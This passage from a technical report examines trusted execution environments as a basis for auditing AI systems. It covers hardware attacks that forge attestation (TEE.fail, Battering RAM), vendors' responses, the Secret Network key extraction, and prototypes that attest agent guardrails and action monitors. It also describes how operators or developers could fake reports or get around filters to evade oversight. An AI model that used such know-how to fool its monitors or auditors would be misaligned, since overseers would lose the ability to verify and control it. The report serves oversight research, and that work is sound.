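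AMD and Intel both called the memory-bus attacks out of scope. AMD said that Battering RAM was outside its published threat model and that it planned no mitigation, and it gave the same answer to TEE.fail four weeks later. Intel said that TEE.fail did not change its earlier statement that such attacks were out of scope. After Battering RAM, Intel had pointed to an encryption feature in some Xeon processors that can provide additional protection, and had urged customers to protect their machines physically, according to SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device*. The Hacker News reports that Arm, whose designs include a similar technology, also called physical attacks out of scope.

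NVIDIA does not seem to have published a comparable advisory on TEE.fail, even though the attack defeated its GPU attestation. Its deployment guide excludes physical attacks, and NVIDIA could reasonably add that the stolen key was Intel's. But an auditor who relies on NVIDIA's online service still needs to know whether the service does anything to detect a GPU report presented from a different computer.

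It is also unclear how Intel and AMD have responded to DDRop. Both had already stated exclusions that cover the attack, so either company could decline to fix it without changing its policy.

#### Out of scope but fixed anyway

Vendors sometimes mitigate attacks that they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (August 2026) described an attack that could let someone run their own code on the security processor, which signs attestation reports. The attack required physical access, so AMD placed it outside the SEV-SNP threat model, but still provided what it called "defense-in-depth" mitigations. It released the first on 10 November 2025, nine months before it disclosed the attack to the public.

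AMD fixed BadRAM, an attack that needed about $10 of equipment. AMD's security bulletin, *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, gives the flaw a CVE number and a severity score of 5.3. The researchers who found BadRAM then built Battering RAM, which gets around the fix, and AMD declined to issue another.

Whether a vendor fixes a flaw seems to depend in practice on whether new firmware can solve it. Firmware stopped BadRAM by checking the memory at start-up, and it could repair the security processor's own code, but it can't add freshness protection to a chip that lacks it. A vendor that calls an attack "out of scope" has therefore not promised a fix, though the attack may still be likely and the vendor may still fix it later.

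A verifier most needs to know whether there is a fixed version it can require. A physical attack with a firmware fix may be less of a problem than one without, even though the vendor excludes both from its threat model.

### The argument over limited threat models

Vendors have good reasons to limit what they promise. Full protection against memory replay would reduce speed and capacity, and most customers rent from companies that already guard their buildings. A written threat model also lets researchers know which results the vendor will treat as flaws, and lets customers know what they must protect on their own. Without one, AMD and Intel could argue about every attack. AMD could hardly have rejected Fabricked, for example, because it had stated that it did not trust the BIOS.

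De Meulemeester, who worked on Battering RAM, says in KU Leuven's announcement that the attack "exposes a fundamental weakness in the way modern chips encrypt memory".

The exclusions are also easy to miss. Confidential computing is sold mainly as a way to protect customers' data even from the cloud provider, which has physical access to its own servers, so a buyer could easily conclude that the protection covers physical access too. The Hacker News's report on DDRop says that with encrypted memory, even someone with physical access to the machine sees only scrambled data. SecurityWeek describes SGX and SEV-SNP as designed to protect data even from malicious insiders. These descriptions come from journalists, not the vendors, but they show how specialists in computer security understand the product. To find AMD's exclusion, a customer has to read a table in a technical paper, which AMD cites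 in its advisories when it declines to fix a flaw.

The critics are right that vendors promise more in their general message than in their technical documents. But the vendors have not hidden the limits, and an auditor has to read a product's threat model before relying on it. Vendors would resolve much of the disagreement by briefly stating in the product's main description that it does not protect against an operator who tampers with the memory connection. This would also discourage policymakers from basing rules on a guarantee that no vendor offers.

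### TCB recovery in practice

TCB recovery takes several steps by different companies. AMD writes the firmware and sends it to server makers, who build it into a new BIOS. The operator installs the BIOS and restarts the server. Attestation reports show the fix only after the restart, and the verifier still has to update its own rules to require it.

Those rules can go out of date quickly. For the EPYC 9004 series, the minimum firmware security version rose from 22 after the BadRAM fix of October 2024 to 23 after the microcode fix of December 2024 and 28 after the Fabricked fix of December 2025. A verifier that set its minimum in October 2024 and never raised it would still accept machines with the two later flaws.

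Version numbers do not always show whether a flaw has been fixed. AMD tells verifiers to check a separate "mitigation bit" as well as the minimum version to confirm the Fabricked fix on EPYC 7003 processors. For the flaw in the security processor's firmware, AMD did not raise the boot loader's version number on that series, and another bit in the report's platform information indicates the fix. Software that checks only the four version numbers would not detect whether that bit was present.

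A fix can also have several parts that arrive at different times. On the EPYC 9004 series, fixing BadRAM required new platform firmware, which AMD released on 20 August 2024, and new SEV firmware, which followed 42 days later. A server with only one of the two was still vulnerable.

#### Mior and Skyfall

The fixes for Mior and Skyfall follow this pattern. The Hacker News reports that AMD dates the SEV firmware for Mior and the microcode for Skyfall to 12 August 2026, three months before the attacks became public. AMD planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior, and to release fixes for embedded chips later.

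Researchers therefore published both attacks before AMD had planned to finish delivering the fixes. It is unclear how much protection the August updates give without the platform firmware. After BadRAM, it is safer to assume that a server with only some of the updates is still vulnerable. Server makers will probably need weeks or months to turn AMD's December firmware into an update that operators can install, so many machines may remain exposed to Mior well into 2027.

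#### The November 2026 advisories

Mior and Skyfall came out in the same week that Intel and AMD published an unusually large set of advisories, more than 50 covering over 200 vulnerabilities (Kovacs, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, 2026). Many concern graphics products and other software unrelated to TEEs. AMD expects to release some updates as late as 2027, according to an automated summary (OffSeq, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, 2026).

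Three of Intel's flaws were critical, all in the helper virtual machine that manages live migration for TDX. One could allow an attacker to run code remotely. In 2024, Microsoft's reviewers had found a way to forge attestation data through the same part of TDX. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-44685* (2026) describes one of the new flaws, which let an attacker bypass authentication by pretending to be someone else. Intel scored it 9.3 out of 10, and nobody is known to have exploited it.

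Intel's score of 9.3 for the migration flaw is far above the 5.9 that AMD gave to Fabricked and, as The Hacker News (2025) reports, to RMPocalypse. Yet Intel and AMD rated the difficulty of exploiting the migration flaw and Fabricked identically. Both attacks require local access and administrator privileges, but no special conditions or help from a user. The scores differ only because Intel rated every type of harm as high, while AMD counted only a loss of integrity in the virtual machine. Scores also depend on the version of the scale. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* gives the same flaw a 3.2 (low) on the older version and a 4.6 (medium) on the newer one.

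An auditor who already rejects virtual machines that can migrate is probably safe from the new Intel flaws, as long as the server has the fix for the earlier forgery. Unlike a patch, turning off a feature the auditor doesn't need can protect against flaws that nobody has found yet.

### Reports from machines without the latest fix

Most unpatched servers belong to companies that are waiting for a BIOS update or a convenient time to restart, so a missing patch does not show that an operator has cheated. But if the unpatched flaw allows forged measurements, the attestation report no longer shows what software is running. The auditor should record the report as an unverified statement by the operator, which is roughly what the auditor would have had without a TEE.

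Setting patch deadlines in advance is a better policy than rejecting every unpatched machine on the day a flaw is published, which would often be impractical. If the server maker has not released an update, the operator cannot comply, and the auditor might lose the ability to monitor systems run by honest operators. Once an installable fix exists, the verifier could immediately refuse to approve new virtual machines on unpatched servers, but keep approving running ones for a fixed number of days. Until then, the operator could move the most sensitive work to unaffected machines or accept an on-site inspector. An overseer that controls something an agent needs, such as a payment credential, could also restrict what the agent may do in the meantime.

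The right response also depends on what the flaw exposes. Skyfall lets the host read data but not change the measurement, so a report from a server without the Skyfall fix is still good evidence about the software. After the patch, the auditor should ensure that any secrets the host may have copied are replaced. Replacing a key will not protect a model that the operator has already decrypted with a copy of it.

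After a server is patched for an integrity flaw, the operator should restart its virtual machines and have each one create new keys. AMD's fixes generally require a restart anyway. The auditor should check a new report, then review older reports from the same server, because the patch does not make them reliable. The auditor cannot tell from the reports alone whether someone forged them, but power records, network logs or an inspector's notes from the same period might support them. Without such support, the auditor should stop treating the older reports as proof that the operator followed the rules.

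The memory-bus attacks have no patch, and none is expected. An attestation forged with TEE.fail can carry the version numbers of a fully updated machine, so requiring a newer version would exclude honest operators with old firmware without stopping a dishonest one who has a stolen key. The auditor has to decide whether other evidence, such as sealed servers and surprise inspections, is strong enough to rule out tampering.

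Vendors also eventually stop supporting old hardware. Intel will phase out SGX after its Diamond Rapids processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Antipov (2026) reports in *Конец эпохи SGX* ("The End of the SGX Era") that Intel has promised security updates until the early 2030s. That date also matters for TDX machines on sale today, because they use an SGX enclave to sign their reports. If someone finds a flaw in that enclave after the updates end, verifiers will have no patched version to require. A ten-year oversight agreement should therefore specify when an operator has to replace its servers.

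## Services that already rely on enclaves

Some blockchain networks and AI companies already depend on TEEs to protect their users' data, so their experience shows what happens when a TEE fails outside the laboratory. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers, called nodes, maintain. The nodes often belong to strangers, and a TEE lets them process data that their owners are not supposed to see. On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, nearly half of all blocks (batches of transactions) come from systems that use trusted computing, according to Allen and colleagues.

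### One key for a whole network

Secret Network is a blockchain designed to keep transactions private. Its nodes store a "consensus seed" inside SGX enclaves, and the network derives its other keys from that seed. In 2022 researchers extracted the seed as part of SGX.Fail, a study of how flaws in SGX affect the services built on it. One of the researchers, Andrew Miller, told The Block that they had found "the master decryption key for the whole network" (*Secret Network says it resolved risk from Intel hardware vulnerability*, 2022).

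The team used a processor flaw that had been public since early August. They ran an ordinary node, which anyone could do, on a machine with a vulnerable processor. They did not need to become one of the 50 validators that token holders select to maintain the chain. Blockworks' *Secret Network Crypto Transactions Not So Secret After All* reports that the seed would have exposed every private transaction since the chain began.

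The researchers alerted SCRT Labs, the network's developer, on 3 October. The next day, according to Secret Network (2022), the developer invalidated the keys that nodes use to register. An upgrade on 2 November removed vulnerable machines from the network until their owners patched them. This response was fast compared with many firmware updates, but the network had kept accepting vulnerable machines for about two months after the flaw became public. Around 20 joined in that time, including the researchers' own.

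Fewer than 5% of the nodes had the flaw, but a single one was enough to expose the whole network. If each of n operators independently has a probability p of leaking a shared secret, the chance that it gets out is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With 100 operators and a 1% risk for each, the combined risk is 63%, so adding operators makes a shared secret less safe. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, points out that adding operators improves integrity. If many operators run the same program, one honest operator can expose a false result.

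The upgrade could not make old transactions private again, because anyone who had already copied the seed could still decrypt them. SCRT Labs began work on a way to replace the seed regularly, so that a stolen seed would reveal only past data.

### What the networks changed in 2025

The WireTap team demonstrated its attack on four blockchain networks: Secret, Phala, Crust and IntegriTEE. On Secret's test network, the researchers used a forged attestation report to pass off their own software as a legitimate enclave, and received the seed. Secret Network says the researchers assured it that they took no confidential data from the live network.

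By the time WireTap became public, Secret had stopped admitting new nodes, drawn up a list of trusted ones and changed its seed. It later reopened in part. A node on Microsoft's Azure cloud can now join without individual approval, because Azure signs a statement that the machine is in its cloud. Other nodes must be on the approved list or be voted in.

Phala shut down its SGX machines and moved to Intel TDX and NVIDIA's confidential computing. On 30 September, Phala (2025) described TDX as "hardened against physical bus-level attacks". TEE.fail broke TDX attestation 28 days later. This time Phala told customers they were safe because its servers were in guarded data centres, an assurance that relies on the security of the buildings rather than on TDX. Oasis, another network built on TEEs, said its layered defences had protected it from WireTap and Battering RAM.

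TEE.fail also affected services that had not been attacked directly. Automata's software checks Intel attestation reports on 11 blockchains, and many other projects rely on it. On a test network, the software accepted a forged report. The TEE.fail paper names three projects that lose their guarantees as a result. However, according to the Ritual employee's review, several of Automata's users have additional controls on who may join.

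The review found that every network that published a response to the attacks either already restricted who could be an operator or began to do so. The people running these services had built networks that would admit anyone with a valid attestation report, but after the attacks none said they would continue to do so. This is strong evidence that they no longer consider attestation sufficient on its own.

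Several networks, including Secret, Phala and Oasis, then launched Proof of Cloud, a scheme in which members check that each other's servers are in secure data centres. When the review appeared, the scheme relied on human witnesses and had no register that the public could search. The paper *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025) proposes a technical way to tie a confidential virtual machine to a known data centre. Intel has specified a signed statement of who owns a processor. Flashbots, which develops software for Ethereum, reports that its verification tools now support "provenance checks" from Google Cloud.

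As with the TEE Anchor proposal, these schemes help an auditor much less if the AI developer owns the data centre.

### Private AI services

Private AI services use TEEs to process requests too demanding for a phone while keeping the company from reading them. The phone checks the server's attestation report before sending anything. Gloria Z notes that an auditor could make nearly the same check, and that publishing every release in a public log makes it harder to give one user a doctored version.

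WhatsApp's Private Processing, which can summarise unread messages, runs on AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), last updated in October 2026, says that the internet company Cloudflare keeps a log of the software and that WhatsApp refuses to connect to any software missing from it. Meta promises eligible researchers access to the binaries, the lists of withdrawn versions and the identities of approved processors. It may delay releasing a binary that contains an embargoed security fix, typically for up to 90 days.

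Meta keeps the AI models and their system prompts (the standing instructions it gives them) private. It records their hashes in the log, so an outsider could notice a new version but not examine it. This may be acceptable for privacy if the surrounding software keeps the model from sending messages elsewhere. The gap is larger for oversight, because an auditor may need to know what the model can do and which requests it has been instructed to refuse.

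Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models on the company's own AI chips. At launch in November 2025, outside verification rested on an auditor's review of the design, and Google promised further attestation and transparency later. The auditor, NCC Group, examined the architecture and then selected components, according to its *Public Report* (2025). It found that, under certain conditions, timing in a relay meant to hide users' internet addresses could reveal their identities. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google rated the risk as low because traffic from many users would obscure the signal. Because an audit like this covers the system at one time, outsiders would need a log to follow every later release. Trail of Bits lists a further audit of Google's service from September 2026.

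Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that an iPhone or Mac cannot handle alone. It promised to publish the software for every production version, and said that devices would refuse any server whose software was not in a public log. The service originally ran only on Apple's servers. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) announced that Apple and Google had built a platform for it on Google Cloud, so some users' privacy may now also depend on how well Google guards its machines.

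Anthropic has published a design for confidential inference, running a model inside a TEE so that the operator cannot see users' data. Gloria Z draws on this design but lists only Apple, WhatsApp, Google and a smaller company, Tinfoil, as having such services in production. Such designs, like the one in NVIDIA's guide, withhold the key to the model's weights until an attestation report passes verification. Outsiders can look for mistakes in a published design, but they need attestation reports and software from a company's live machines to check that the company follows it.

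### What auditors found at WhatsApp

NCC Group and Trail of Bits audited Private Processing before its launch. NCC Group reported 21 findings and Trail of Bits reported 28, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) rates 8 of its 28 findings as high severity, 4 as medium, 4 as low and 12 as informational.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes four of the serious problems, none of which required breaking AMD's hardware to exploit.

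- The virtual machine loaded some configuration files after the measurement. A malicious insider could have used them to run extra code, and the attestation report would still have looked correct.
- The measurement did not cover the tables that tell an operating system what hardware is present. A hostile hypervisor could have used false tables to reach protected memory.
- WhatsApp accepted the patch level that the firmware reported about itself. Compromised old firmware could have claimed to be up to date. The app now takes the patch level from AMD's signed certificate.
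- The attestation report contained nothing specific to the user's connection. Anyone who broke into one machine once could have reused its report and keys indefinitely.

Meta fixed 16 of the 28 issues before launch and partly fixed another four. It left the other eight, all of low or informational severity, and gave reasons for each. To address the last problem in the list, Meta added a random number from the user's connection to each report. This prevents simple reuse of a report, but Sardar and colleagues later found that this method and six others do not stop relay attacks.

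These results are useful to an overseer because an AI developer could leave the same gaps by accident or on purpose. Two of the four results concern data that the measurement didn't cover, so an auditor who compared only the measurement with the expected value would have approved the system in both cases.

### Matching the software to its source code

An outsider who has read a service's source code still has to confirm that the machines run that code. In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was possible for 115 TEE projects. Only 27 provided both source code and a measurement or binary to compare it with. The team could reproduce the measurement for ten of those 27, three of them only with unpublished information from the developers. The remaining 105 of the 115 projects (91%) were not reproducible.

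The sample was mostly SGX projects and included many academic prototypes, so the figure does not describe commercial confidential virtual machines very well. But even among the non-academic projects, only 12% were reproducible. The enclave that the messaging app Signal uses to find which of a user's contacts have the app passed without help. Phala and Oasis Sapphire failed. Secret's SGX software could not pass because its developers sign the enclave with an undisclosed key. For Secret's newer software, the team reproduced the measurement on AMD, but only two of the five values on Intel TDX.

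Most of the causes the researchers could identify were mundane, such as an undocumented folder name or a missing list of software versions. Reproduction succeeded for 43% of projects built with tools designed for it, compared with 5% of those with no stated build system. Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 SGX developers, and only one described reproducibility as a priority. An overseer could therefore probably get much better results by requiring reproducible builds as a condition of approval. According to Trail of Bits, Meta has not fully achieved reproducibility either, so researchers can inspect WhatsApp's binaries but cannot fully confirm which source code produced them.

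### The search for real attacks

None of these services has confirmed an attack on its TEEs by anyone other than researchers. Google looked for exploitation of the five TDX 1.5 flaws found in its second review, and Swidowski and colleagues report "no evidence of active exploitation" among customers of Google's confidential virtual machines. This is unsurprising for the most serious flaw, which needed a feature that Google had never enabled. The finding also covers only Google's cloud, not companies that run their own servers.

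SCRT Labs likewise said in 2022 that it knew of no malicious use of the flaw in Secret Network. It had some evidence for this, because every node has to publish details of its enclave when it joins. The company could therefore count the vulnerable machines that had joined since the flaw became public. Apart from the researchers' own machines, it traced nearly all of them to known participants. However, someone who discovered the flaw earlier could already have had a node. The public record also shows only who could have extracted the seed, because the extraction takes place on the attacker's own machine. The researchers told Blockworks that nobody can know whether it had happened before.

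The value of finding no attacks depends on how likely an investigation is to detect one. If p is the probability of an attack before anyone looks, and d is the chance that the investigation would detect it, then the probability of an attack after a search that finds nothing is

P = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose the probability of an attack was 10% before the investigation. If the investigation would catch nine attacks in ten, finding nothing lowers that probability to about 1%. If it would catch one in twenty, finding nothing lowers it only to 9.5%. The memory-bus attacks are probably close to the second case when the operator is the attacker.

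Secret's seed gave access to private data but not to users' funds, so a spy could have read transactions for years without causing the kind of loss that usually exposes a theft.

### Known operators and strangers

Apple, Google and Meta choose the companies and buildings that house their servers, so their users rely on guards, locks and staff as well as on the TEE. Meta also restricts its service to approved processors. An open blockchain network has no such protection. If it admits any machine with a valid report, it may admit one that an attacker has had at home for months.

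Dionna Glaze, who worked on firmware transparency at Google before moving to Apple, defends relying on a known operator in a statement quoted in the Ritual employee's review. Glaze argues that customers must still trust the host, and that confidential computing is meant to make it too expensive to force a cloud company to hand over their data. Glaze adds that the company would hesitate to order its staff to steal from customers, since one whistleblower could ruin a business worth billions. The reviewer is less confident about secret government demands, noting that the United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer.

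Glaze's argument depends on the operator losing more than it would gain by cheating. That is plausible for a cloud company with thousands of customers, but less so for an AI developer trying to hide a forbidden training run from an auditor.

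## Prototypes that use attestation to enforce limits on AI agents

Private AI services use attestation to show users that nobody can read their messages. Researchers have also built prototypes that use it to show that an AI agent is working under a particular limit, such as a filter on its answers or a list of permitted actions. The prototypes work, but they prove only that a certain program ran.

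An agent is a language model working in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as searching the web or sending an email. Other software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. To limit the agent, a developer puts a program between the model and its tools that checks each proposed action against a published rule and passes on only those that comply. The developer runs this program in a TEE so that the measurement covers both the program and the rule.

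The program then produces evidence for each answer. If x is the user's request and r the response, it computes

d = H( x ‖ r )

and asks for an attestation report that contains d. The verifier checks the report as usual and recomputes d. If everything matches and the hardware is sound, the published program handled that request and returned that response.

The limit is useful only if the agent has to act through the program. This is true of an email account whose password exists only inside the TEE, but not of a tool that accepts requests from anywhere. A verifier can't tell from the attestation report which case applies.

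### Proof-of-Guardrail

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built such a system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use many tools and talk to people on chat platforms. They were concerned about developers who advertise a safety filter, or "guardrail", and then don't run it. Users cannot check this, because developers usually keep an agent's instructions secret.

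In this design, the filter and the program around it are open source, and the TEE measures both at launch. The developer then loads the private agent into the running environment. Users can get proof that the filter ran, while the agent's workings stay private. In a demonstration on Telegram, people talking to the agent could ask for this proof in the chat before deciding whether to trust its advice.

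The prototype ran on Nitro Enclaves, a TEE that Amazon offers on its rented servers. Jin and colleagues trust Amazon's hypervisor to measure the code correctly and protect the signing keys, whereas Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP treat the hypervisor as a possible attacker. The prototype's design suits a small developer who rents a server from Amazon, but it would not help an auditor who distrusts the company running the hypervisor.

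The team simulated three kinds of tampering. Verification failed, as it should, in all 10 trials with a changed line of filter code, all 100 with a changed byte in the attestation report, and all 100 with a changed response. These tests show that the team implemented the checks correctly, but they don't test the TEE itself. A false report with a genuine signature, like those in the attacks on AMD and Intel, would have passed.

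The proof makes the agent slower, mainly because of encryption and because the enclave has to reach the network through a relay.

| Task | With proof | Without a TEE | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter (Llama Guard 3) | 547 ms | 421 ms | 30% |
| Response in the content test | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38% |
| Fact checker (Loki) | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 28% |
| Response in the fact-checking test | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 25% |

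Jin and colleagues give the average as 34%, although the plain mean of these four figures is 30%. The percentages are rough because the times varied a lot between responses. Producing a report took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. A person chatting with the agent would barely notice these delays, but they would add up for an agent that takes thousands of steps.

The server cost $0.192 an hour, about 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small server that can run OpenClaw without a TEE. The difference is mostly because the enclave has to hold an entire operating system and supporting software in memory, which requires a larger server. Paying about $138 instead of $7.50 for a 30-day month may matter to a hobbyist but would hardly matter to an AI company.

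The prototype's attestation report also does not show which models were running. The agent's language model, GPT-5.1, ran on outside servers, as did Llama Guard 3, which judged whether content was safe. The measured code specifies which services to call and can confirm that it has reached the right ones, but the verifier has to trust those services to run the expected models or ask for separate evidence.

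### When the filter runs and still misses

The most important number in the paper is Llama Guard 3's recall for unsafe content, which was 0.54 on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The filter caught 54 of every 100 unsafe items. Attestation does not make the filter more accurate, so even a perfectly attested copy would miss the other 46. Of every 100 items the filter flagged, 41 were harmless.

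A simple formula shows how the filter's quality and the attestation combine. If a is the probability that the filter really ran and r is its recall, the chance that it fails to stop an unsafe item is

P = 1 − a × r

With perfect attestation, a is 1 and P is 46%. If there were a one-in-ten chance that the operator had faked the report and removed the filter, P would be 51%, so removing all doubt about the hardware would lower P by only five percentage points. Raising the filter's recall to 0.90 while keeping the same doubt would lower P to 19%. When the filter is this weak, an overseer would gain much more from improving it than from using a better TEE.

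The 0.54 figure comes from one small model, released in 2024 and tested on conversations. Newer filters may well do better, and a filter for an agent's actions faces different problems. The fact checker did better at its own task, catching 81 of 100 false claims, but it also marked 39 of 100 true claims as false.

Jin and colleagues warn that their system "should not yet be interpreted or advertised as proof of safety". In their example, a financial news agent presents a valid proof but misleads its users, because its developer has found a way around the filter. Users need the filter's code to be public so that they can check the measurement, but a dishonest developer can study the same code. The team recommends that verifiers accept only filters that the research community has tested and considers good practice. Most users can't judge a filter's quality and would have to rely on the research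 community's judgement.

### Exact rules and judgement calls

A program can check some limits exactly, which rules out this kind of error. In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) built a system that uses both exact rules and a language model's judgement, and runs on Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100. They designed it for regulatory sandboxes, the supervised test environments that the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up.

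Before the agent starts, a separate planning model reads the user's request and lists the tool calls the task should need. A monitor then compares each action the agent proposes, including its details, with the next item on the list and blocks any action that differs. Other exact rules limit the agent's use of the operating system and stop it after a time limit. A language model judges an action only when the rule needs interpretation, for example when the agent tries to send personal data and the monitor has to decide whether European or American privacy law allows it.

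The monitor records every action, whether allowed or blocked, in a chain. If m is the hash of the record of action number i, the chain's value after that action is

c (i) = H( c (i − 1) ‖ i ‖ m )

If anyone changes, removes or reorders a record, the final value changes. The TEE therefore needs to sign only one report for a whole run, which takes about 4 milliseconds. Several regulators can check the same record independently, without seeing the model's weights.

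Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX with three agents and simulated versions of 333 tools, such as email and shopping services. The exact rules blocked every violation and allowed every permitted action. The judge blocked all the unlawful disclosures by two of the agents but only 81.8% of those by the third, and it allowed between 90% and 96% of the lawful ones. The tests are too different to compare these results with Llama Guard 3's, which look much worse. Duddu and colleagues wrote their cases in matching pairs that differed only in who received the data and whether the person had consented.

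An agent often learns something halfway through a task and has to change its plan. KNOX's exact rules would block the new step even if it were harmless, a drawback these percentages don't show. Duddu and colleagues consider this acceptable in a sandbox, where the share of blocked actions is useful information for a regulator. A company that sells an agent to customers would probably find such strict rules impractical.

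KNOX added less than 1% to the running time, not counting the overhead of the TEE itself, which was under 7% in earlier benchmarks. The total is still well below the overhead of Proof-of-Guardrail, so most of Proof-of-Guardrail's delay seems to come from the Nitro prototype rather than attestation itself.

KNOX's hardware attestation report does not directly show that the system installed the operating-system restrictions for a request, because KNOX sets new restrictions for each request after the TDX measurement is fixed. The signed record does show which restrictions should apply. Duddu and colleagues suggest adding the restrictions to the TDX registers that software can update after launch, but leave this for future work.

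*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, another platform that combines attestation with written policies. Omega isolates agents from one another inside the protected environment so that several customers can share a server.

### Attesting a model's test results

A filter limits individual actions, but an overseer may also want evidence about the model that proposes them. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for agents, distinguishes attestation that an agent runs particular code from attestation that a particular model produced an output. Proof-of-Guardrail attests only to the code.

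Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to tie a model's answers to its results in a safety test. It is meant for cases where the company will not show the auditor its model and the auditor will not show the company its test questions, which the company could use to cheat. The procedure has three steps:

1. If the model is too large for the TEE, the company loads it into one that compresses it. The TEE signs a statement linking the hash of the smaller version to that of the original.
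2. The company and the auditor each send encrypted files to a TEE, the model from one and the test from the other. The TEE runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, with an attestation report that identifies the model and the test by their hashes.
3. When a customer uses the model, another TEE checks that its hash matches the one in the log and refuses to run it otherwise. Each answer comes with a report linking the question, the answer, the model and the test score.

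The team built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves with a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small open model, and ran 500 prompts from each of three tests. The prototype scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. The two gave toxic answers at similar rates, 2.4% and 2.6%.

The prototype was slow because Nitro Enclaves could not use a GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, compared with 202 on a GPU, so a 500-word answer would take about six minutes. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an ordinary CPU and $0.12 on the GPU. The enclave was therefore about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues say their system was 21.7 times as expensive, but that figure compares the ordinary CPU with the GPU.

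These figures are a poor guide to the overhead attested audits would have today. Schnabl and colleagues expected a GPU with confidential computing to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times, and the benchmarks cited by Duddu and colleagues suggest that it is now far smaller.

Two other limits would remain even with faster hardware. If the company tests a compressed model and sells the full one, the auditor has to accept the compressed model's score as an approximation of the full model's. The score also describes only how the model answered the auditor's questions, and does not restrict an agent that someone later builds from the model by adding tools and new instructions.

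Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several vendors. If each of three platforms independently had a 10% chance of being broken, the chance that an attacker could forge all three reports would be 0.1%. But every platform would hold the model and the test questions, so each extra one would raise the risk of a leak, as with the blockchain networks' shared keys. With three platforms, that risk would be 27%. The platforms are also less independent than these calculations assume, since TEE.fail exploited the same weakness in Intel's and AMD's memory encryption.

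The paper says that memory encryption protects data in use from physical attackers. The memory-bus attacks have since disproved this for Intel and AMD servers, which the paper names as possible alternatives to Nitro. The attacks did not target Nitro Enclaves.

### What AI providers let outsiders check

Most companies use leading AI models through a provider's online interface (its API), so what an outsider can verify depends on the evidence available there. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, as of 22 May 2026, for 20 ways of overseeing AI models in use. Fifteen already had some basis in commercial products. Attestation from a TEE was not among them, because none of the four providers offered it to customers of its main API.

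The necessary hardware already existed. Google rents out confidential virtual machines and Amazon has Nitro Enclaves, but neither company connected them to the API through which it sells access to AI models. Ansari attributes this to product decisions and estimates that providers could add attestation within two or three years if a regulator required it. Services such as WhatsApp's Private Processing support this view, since they already give users' devices attestation reports. But these services are separate from the main AI APIs, and a business that builds an agent on one of those APIs gets no such report.

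Anthropic signs its models' reasoning, and Google signs both its models' reasoning and their requests to use tools. When a customer sends this material back, the provider can confirm that its own model wrote it and that nobody has changed it. Outside parties can't check these signatures. Even if they could, the signatures would prove little about the provider, because it holds the key and could sign anything.

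Ansari also rated how well each method would work against different adversaries. The ratings below are for the deployer, Ansari's term for an adversary that runs the AI system.

| Method | Low capability | Medium capability | State-level capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filters | Adequate | Inadequate | Inadequate |
| Rules on an agent's actions | Adequate | Inadequate | Inadequate |
| Isolated environments for tools | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate |
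| Signed tool calls | Adequate | Adequate | Partial |
| TEE attestation | Partial | Adequate | Partial |

None of the 20 methods was adequate against a state-level deployer, and 17 were inadequate. The pattern makes sense because someone who controls the servers can switch off a filter but can't easily forge a signature.

The individual ratings are less convincing. Ansari rates TEE attestation as working better against a medium-capability deployer than against a weak one, which is odd. It gets only a partial rating at the state level because a state might compromise the vendor's keys or attestation system. But a medium-sized company could easily afford to steal an Intel key with TEE.fail, so "adequate" seems too generous for a deployer that owns its servers. Ansari made these ratings alone. A second person checked only seven of the ratings of how ready the methods were for use, and agreed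 with five.

### Agent, developer or host

The prototypes assume different adversaries, so it is hard to apply the attack record to them as a group. Jin and colleagues distrust the agent's developer and trust the host. Duddu and colleagues worry about malicious text that an agent reads on the web. They also treat the host's software as untrusted, but exclude physical attacks. An overseer therefore has to decide whom it distrusts before it can tell which known attacks matter.

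An AI agent cannot open a server or attach a device to the memory, so the memory-bus attacks matter only if a person carries them out. Software attacks apply more directly, but most of the recent ones need control of the hypervisor, which an agent inside a virtual machine does not normally have. If a company lets an agent administer its servers, the overseer should treat that agent as a host without physical access.

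A TEE also offers limited protection against an untrusted agent. Its hardware protects what is inside from what is outside, and both Proof-of-Guardrail and KNOX run the agent inside, next to the program that limits it. Ordinary software has to keep the two apart. In KNOX's tests, the monitor alone prevented 74% of unauthorised requests to the operating system, and adding the operating system's own restrictions raised this to 100%. This internal separation is the most important guarantee here, and the attacks on Intel and AMD hardly test it. Omega's isolation between agents addresses part of the problem.

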